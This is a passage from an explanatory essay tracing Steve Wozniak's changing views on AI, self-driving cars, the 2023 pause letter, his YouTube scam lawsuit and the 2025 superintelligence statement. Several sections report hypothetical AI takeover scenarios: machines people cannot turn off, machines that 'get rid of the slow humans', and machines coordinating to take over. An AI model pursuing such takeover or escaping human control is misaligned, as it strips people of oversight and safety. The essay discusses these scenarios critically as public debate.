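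Progress can still be quick. The roboticist Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he posted a set of household challenges in September 2025. Robots beat them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence used under nine hours of task-specific training data for most of the challenges it attempted. But its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, and the one that turned a key had probably trained on those particular locks. Results were much worse over a wider range of chores. Ticong (2026) reported in April, in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, that Stanford's AI Index found robots failed about 88% of household tasks.

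None of these demonstrations tested a robot on Hall's full protocol. Robots in the first half of 2026 would probably have failed it in most homes, most likely in the kitchen, since language models can already handle the conversation at the door.

### Gods, pets or ants

By 2011 Wozniak had gone from doubting that machines would ever be intelligent to suggesting that they would replace people. At a business congress on Australia's Gold Coast around the start of June, he said people would become "the pets, the dogs of the house". He argued that each new technology does work people used to do and leaves them less relevant, and that once machines do the high-level thinking as well, nobody can turn them off (Softpedia, 2011). He admitted that his line about the machines winning was "partly a joke".

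He did not say what had changed his mind since 2007, but Siri may have given him new evidence. He had tried the voice assistant before Apple bought it, and later said it had changed his life and felt like talking to a friend. In 2007 he had dismissed the idea that people would talk to computers instead of typing, but on the Gold Coast he said that machines were close to really understanding people.

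From then on, Wozniak addressed both whether machines would match human minds and whether that would be bad for people, but his answers to the two questions did not change together.

| Date | Would machines match people? | Would that be bad for people? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | No, never | He did not say |
| Mid-2011 | Yes, and soon | They would become pets, half in jest |
| March 2015 | Yes, "no question" | Yes |
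| June 2015 | Yes, in hundreds of years | No |
| October 2016 | Probably not | No |
| January 2018 | Not in the foreseeable future | No |

His forecasts did not change steadily between those dates. In February 2014 he doubted that computers would ever become conscious, according to MacDailyNews' *Woz has harsh words for Microsoft and the NSA* (2014).

A year later he was at his gloomiest, telling the Australian Financial Review in March 2015 that "the future is scary and very bad for people." He predicted that machines would come to think faster than people and would "get rid of the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently. He didn't know whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as ants that get stepped on. Entis (2015) reported in *The Future of AI Is ‘Scary and Very Bad for People’* that recent advances had persuaded Wozniak that Ray Kurzweil was at least partly right.

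Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, argues that computing power grows exponentially. Repeated doubling looks almost flat for a long time before it shoots up, so people notice it late. He expected machines to match the brain's processing by 2045. "His formulas were right and I bought in!" Wozniak recalled in Statii News' *Steve Wozniak explains why he used to agree with Elon Musk* (2018), a repost of a CNBC article. He said he spent two years telling audiences that machines would be conscious. Kurzweil's argument influenced him at least as much as anything a machine had done, but it predicts only how fast computers will be, not whether a fast computer will have its own aims or push people aside.

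Wozniak stopped being afraid within three months but kept his forecast. At a chip maker's forum in Austin in June 2015, he said that machines would be smart enough to know "they have to keep nature, and humans are part of nature" (Snyder, 2015, *Apple’s co-founder*). He said they would also help people because people had been the "gods originally". Being a pet now sounded pleasant to him. He told the audience that he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others" (ITPro, *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*).

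Wozniak had no new evidence for this change. In March he had assumed that intelligent machines would care about efficiency, and in June he assumed that they would care about nature. Intelligent machines would not necessarily care about either. People know that other species are part of nature, and they have still driven many of them to extinction. The only factual change was that he now put the machines' rule hundreds of years away, and he gave no reason for it.

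A month after the Austin talk, Wozniak signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published it in July 2015. The letter called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", such as armed quadcopters that find and kill people on their own. Fortune (2015) named Wozniak among the signers, and Portside's reprint, *Autonomous Weapons*, lists him as an Apple co-founder. Signing was compatible with what he had said in Austin, because the letter was about weapons that armies might use within years, while the machines he expected to be kind were in the distant future.

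### "I reversed myself"

In October 2016 Wozniak dropped both his forecast about AI and his fear of it. He gave two main reasons in Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*. First, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, would not make machines think the way people do. Second, machines lacked the intuition to ask themselves what to do next or think of an approach that might work. He added that if machines that think independently did somehow arise, they would be humanity's partners.

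Wozniak had already raised the point about Moore's law in March 2015, when, according to Quartz, he suggested that the physical limits of chips might slow the machines down. He gave the same facts more weight the second time, although the biggest AI news in between suggested that progress was not slowing. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game that experts had long thought depended on intuition.

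Wozniak repeated the reversal in Stockholm in January 2018. MacDailyNews' *Woz explains why he no longer agrees with Elon Musk* quotes a CNBC report in which he said, "Artificial intelligence doesn't scare me at all." He now compared AI with children, who he thought were far ahead of any machine. At a software conference in Orlando that October, he said that a program could learn to identify dogs from thousands of pictures but couldn't tell a real dog from one on a poster, as a one-year-old can. According to Moore's 2018 report for TechRadar, he also argued that machines could take over only if every machine talked to every other, which "isn't going to happen". The comparison with children was a better kind of argument than his earlier ones because it rested on something that AI did badly at the time, but it didn't show that the weakness would last.

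His claim about choosing what to do next is easier to check now. At a business forum in Sydney, he had described intuition as a person organizing a problem and coming up with a method for solving it. He said computers could do quadrillions of operations a second without doing that, according to CIO Australia's *Self-programming machines next phase of computer science*.

The AI company Anthropic tested part of this ability with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of research proposals that experienced AI safety researchers had compared. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals from the researchers' prompts. Machines can therefore now suggest an approach to a problem, which Wozniak had said they could not do. The models did worse at choosing between approaches. Anthropic estimated that other researchers would agree with the verdicts 77% of the time. The best model on the test, Claude Fable 5,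 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Self-driving cars

Wozniak's views on cars followed the evidence more closely than his other views on AI, probably because he drove the cars. He had been enthusiastic about "Level 5" vehicles, which drive themselves everywhere and never need a person to take over. But he owned Teslas and saw the company fail to keep its promises. At the Stockholm event in 2018, he said he no longer trusted any statement from Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, though he still loved the car, according to Meyer (2018), in *Steve Wozniak Doesn’t Know Whether to Believe in Elon Musk Anymore*.

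In October 2019, Wozniak told a car-industry conference in Las Vegas that he had "really given up" on Level 5 autonomy and did not know whether it would come in his lifetime. A human driver who meets debris or a detour can recognize that the situation is new and still work out what to do. He said companies had misled the public into thinking that a car could do the same. Morris (2019) also reports, in *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Pumps the Brakes on Autonomous Vehicles*, that he felt safe with the existing systems, which kept a human driver as a backup.

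Wozniak's forecast has held up better than his reason for it. Rivière and Denain report that self-driving cars are now in widespread use, and robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Unexpected events happen on city streets every day, so these cars must handle much of what Wozniak thought they couldn't. But the services operate only within set areas, and some rely on people monitoring them remotely. Wozniak's doubts were about Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, and none exists as of 2026.

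Driving also turned out to be easier to automate than making coffee. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot needs less precision to move around than to handle objects. It can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not alarm Wozniak at first. He again discussed the future of AI and self-driving cars in Civo's *Keynote with Steve Wozniak*, and in February 2023 he still expected people to stay in control. That month he told CNBC that ChatGPT was impressive but could make horrible mistakes because it did not know what it was to be human. He had made much the same objection to self-driving cars. In March he signed a letter asking AI labs to pause.

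## What has Wozniak called for since 2023, and why?

Since 2023 Wozniak has signed two public calls to hold back the most advanced AI. In interviews he has also asked for labels on AI-made content, stricter regulation, and a person to be held responsible for whatever AI produces. He worries mostly about fraud, while the organizers of the two calls worried more about people losing control of AI.

### The pause letter

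The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, released the pause letter in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They argued that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, even their builders, could understand or reliably control. They also feared propaganda, mass unemployment and, eventually, nonhuman minds that would replace people. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduces the text.

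The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request was aimed at the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4. The organizers did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Some reports suggested a broader request, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AI makes online scams more plausible* (2023) described it as a "complete pause in AI development". The companies were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that outside experts could check. For the longer term, the signers wanted watermarks to identify AI-made content and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

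Wozniak was among the more than 1,100 people who had signed the letter by March 29, according to Fortune (2023). They also included Elon Musk and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The letter got a lot of attention, but no major lab paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July, and Google kept training its Gemini models and released them in December.

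### People who trick you

Wozniak explained his worries in several interviews that spring, most fully to the BBC in May. He focused on what dishonest people would do with AI and said little about what AI might do by itself. He said programs like ChatGPT could write text that "sounds so intelligent", so a scammer no longer had to write well to be convincing. The Law Society of Ireland quoted him as saying that AI was open to "the ones that want to trick you about who they are". He did not expect AI to replace people, because it had no emotions.

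Wozniak wanted clear labels on AI content. He also thought that whoever published something made with AI should answer for it, since "a human really has to take the responsibility", Fortune reported. He wanted regulation of the big technology companies, which felt they could "get away with anything", according to Business Insider's *Apple's co-founder says AI will make it easier for 'bad actors'* (2023). But Silicon UK's *Apple Co-Founder Wozniak Warns Over AI Misuse* noted that he doubted regulation would work, because he thought the pursuit of money usually wins.

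A six-month pause would have done very little about this, because GPT-4 and ChatGPT could already write a persuasive email from a fake bank, and the pause would not have applied to existing products. The letter also called for watermarks and liability rules, which were less well known but much closer to what Wozniak wanted.

He also told the BBC that "we can't stop the technology", about six weeks after signing a letter that asked labs to pause part of it. The two positions are just about consistent if he saw the pause as a way to give society time to catch up. In Barcelona in March 2025, he again described AI as a powerful tool that criminals would use (Gülen, 2025).

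### The YouTube lawsuit

Wozniak had a personal reason to think about impostors. Since at least May 2020, criminals had been using his name and face on YouTube to steal cryptocurrency. In July 2020, he and 17 people who had lost money sued YouTube and its owner, Google.

In *Wozniak v. YouTube, LLC* (2024), the California Court of Appeal described how the fraud worked, based on the plaintiffs' allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage of the case. The criminals broke into a popular channel, renamed it after a famous person or company and deleted its videos. They then played footage of Wozniak, Bill Gates or Musk speaking at a conference, surrounded by text promising that anyone who sent bitcoin would get twice as much back. Bots inflated the viewer and like counts, and the video appeared to be live. They also hijacked Wozniak's own channel.

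The criminals behind these videos took real footage of Wozniak talking about bitcoin and "put a nice frame around it", his wife, Janet, said in CBS News' *Steve Wozniak on fighting internet scams*. The videos were not deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered imitations of real people. Janet learned of the scam when a victim emailed to ask when the money would arrive. Wozniak's best-known experience of fraud therefore shows that impostors can succeed without AI. It supports his fear only indirectly, by suggesting that if a recycled video could fool people, a fake made to order might fool more.

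The legal obstacle was Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A trial court dismissed the whole lawsuit on that ground in 2022. On appeal, the plaintiffs argued that they were suing over YouTube's own conduct, not over the videos.

The appeal judges tested this by checking whether each claim depended on what the criminals had posted. They contrasted Wozniak's case with one against Snapchat, over a filter that displayed the user's speed. Parents of young men killed in a high-speed crash could sue because they blamed the filter itself, not another user's post. Without the scam videos, Wozniak and the others would probably have had nothing to sue about. The judges considered six arguments.

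| What the plaintiffs argued | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| YouTube's weak security let criminals take over channels | Barred, because the harm came from the videos they then showed |
| YouTube designed its view counts and "live" labels badly | Barred for the same reason |
| YouTube failed to warn users about the scam | Barred, because the warning would have been about users' content |
| YouTube sold ads to the criminals and recommended their videos | Barred, because the criminals made the ads and the recommendation system treated all videos alike |
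| YouTube misused personal data and broke its promises about security | Barred, because the claims still depended on the videos and the promises were only general policies |
| YouTube left "verified" badges on hijacked channels | Possibly allowed, if the plaintiffs could rewrite the claim |

The badges were different because YouTube, not its users, made them and supplied the information they showed, which was that YouTube had checked who owned the channel. But the plaintiffs also had to show that the badges contributed materially to the fraud, and their complaint was too vague. Only seven of the 17 victims said they had relied on one. Wozniak's personal claim was that the criminals had used his likeness without his consent. The surviving argument was weaker for him than for the victims because the court could not see how a badge made that use any more illegal.

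In March 2024 the court reversed the dismissal and let the plaintiffs rewrite the badge claims, without saying whether those claims would succeed. Wikipedia's statement that Wozniak "won" is misleading, since no court has found YouTube liable or awarded him anything. Bloomberg Law's *Steve Wozniak Gets Second Chance to Sue YouTube for Bitcoin Scam* (2024) and law professor Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Applies to Claims Over Hijacked Accounts (Except Maybe Verified Accounts)* (2024) both describe the ruling accurately in their titles.

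In August 2025, CBS News reported that the case had been stuck in court for five years. Business Today's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak sues YouTube over Bitcoin scam* (2025) made it sound like a new lawsuit. Google told CBS that it acts quickly when it detects violations, but Janet Wozniak said she had reported the video several times and YouTube had left it up. CBS also interviewed Jennifer Marion, who lost $59,000 in bitcoin. She said she had trusted the video partly because it came from "a verified business". Marion was not one of the 17 victims named in the 2024 opinion, but her account is the kind of evidence needed to support the badge claim.

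In the same report, Wozniak's lawyer, Brian Danitz, put AI scams on the internet at over $10 billion. This is an advocate's estimate, given without a source, and it looks high. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded about $16.6 billion in reported losses from all internet crime in 2024. However, many victims never report fraud, and Danitz may have been counting other countries too.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

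On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second call, and Wozniak signed that as well. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is one sentence long. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which a short preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until two conditions were met:

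1. There is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably.
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition proposed in 2025 goes much further than the 2023 pause letter, whose signers wanted a break of at least six months and used an existing model as the threshold. The prohibition has no end date, and a lab could not easily tell in advance whether its next model would be prohibited. The sentence calling for it also doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or measure public support.

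Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said in a written comment quoted by The Daily Beast that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the condition about science but leaves out the public, who under the statement could refuse superintelligence even if every expert thought it was safe.

More than 800 public figures initially signed, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

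Unlike Bengio and Russell, who published their reasons for signing, Wozniak doesn't seem to have given any. The preamble lists people becoming economically obsolete, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security and even human extinction. He had hardly mentioned most of these since 2015, and his signature alone does not show which of them he had in mind.

### "Too dry and too perfect"

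Asked about AI in interviews for Apple's fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, Wozniak said he hardly used it and was "disappointed a lot" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI*). He found its answers "too dry and too perfect", and complained that when he asked it questions, it gave him broad or unnecessary information instead of a direct answer. In an interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *'I am not a fan of AI'*, he said he wanted to know that "some human being like myself is thinking".

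At Lehigh University in Pennsylvania the same year, Wozniak was more specific about what he wanted. GovTech's *Steve Wozniak Calls for AI Regulation at Lehigh University Event* reports that he asked for stricter regulation and blamed the industry for deepfakes and for chatbots that invent facts. He thought a user should be able to click on any sentence from a chatbot and see exactly where it came from. He doubted companies would allow this, because of the "illegality" in how they had trained their models.

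Companies have legal reasons to keep their training data private. Linking to sources is also technically difficult because a language model composes new sentences instead of copying them from documents, so there is often no single source to link to. A chatbot that searches the web first can link to the pages it used, which gives Wozniak part of what he asked for.

He told the Lehigh audience that AI was like a reporter and "the human being has to be the editor", which is close to what he said in 2023 about a human taking responsibility. He was happy for people to use AI to come up with ideas, but advised the university to test students in person. He also said AI could not yet displace programmers because it often left tasks incomplete. That argument was weak by 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI labs, though a company may still want a person to check it.

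In May, Wozniak spoke at the graduation ceremony of Grand Valley State University, which gave him one of his honorary doctorates. Graduates elsewhere had been booing speakers who praised AI. Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) reported that Wozniak's audience cheered when he told them, "You all have AI … actual intelligence." Mantella, who was on stage, recalled in *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak’s affirmation of humans over AI. Leaders, pay attention* (2026) that the audience erupted rather than applauding politely. Nautilus dates the speech to May 1, but the video embedded in PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again* is labeled May 2, which is more likely to be right.

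Wozniak then joked that he had spent his life watching people try to make a brain, and that the engineers at one company had worked out how to do it. It takes nine months, he said. This was a kind thing to tell graduates worried about finding work, but it was not an argument about what AI will be able to do.

His talk in Zurich, which the podcaster Alan Frei posted on June 16, was more somber. According to CEOInterviews.AI's summary of the transcript, Wozniak said that relatives had lost $400,000 to scams that used AI. If so, the danger he had described to the BBC in 2023 had affected his own family. He also repeated that AI would not replace workers, because somebody has to verify what it produces.

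### Can he hold both views?

In October 2025, Wozniak called for a ban on machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Within months, he told audiences that AI could not give him a direct answer.

There is a good case that these views are compatible. The Statement welcomes AI tools in its preamble, saying they "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", but objects to the companies' goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. Wozniak was complaining about the tools he had tried, and a person can find those disappointing and still not want anyone to build something far more powerful. He doesn't have to think that superintelligence is likely, since a small chance of losing control of it could be reason enough to sign. His complaints may even support the prohibition. If nobody can trace where a chatbot's answer came from, it is hard to see how scientists could agree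 that a much more capable system was under control.

Some of Wozniak's objections concern what kind of thing a computer is, so a better model would not obviously answer them. He said in 2023 that AI would not replace people because it lacks emotion, and at Lehigh that it "doesn't really understand things". If machines can never understand anything, and need understanding to match people, then superintelligence is impossible and there is no need to prohibit it.

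Wozniak's point about emotion is easier to reconcile with his signature than his point about understanding. Superintelligence is defined by how well it performs cognitive tasks, and a machine might do those better than any person without feeling anything. But Wozniak treats the lack of understanding as a practical limit that leaves machines needing a human editor. If he thinks that limit is permanent, his signature was at most a precaution, but if he thinks it is temporary, his assurances to workers hold only while it lasts, which he hasn't told them.

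He has also not explained how anyone could enforce a prohibition on a technology that he said in 2023 could not be stopped. He might answer that millions of people already have chatbots, whereas only a few companies have the computing power to attempt superintelligence. That distinction would be reasonable, but he has not made it in public. Most likely he signed because he wants people to stay in charge of machines, as he has said fairly consistently since 2023, and did not try to reconcile signing with his doubts about what machines can do.
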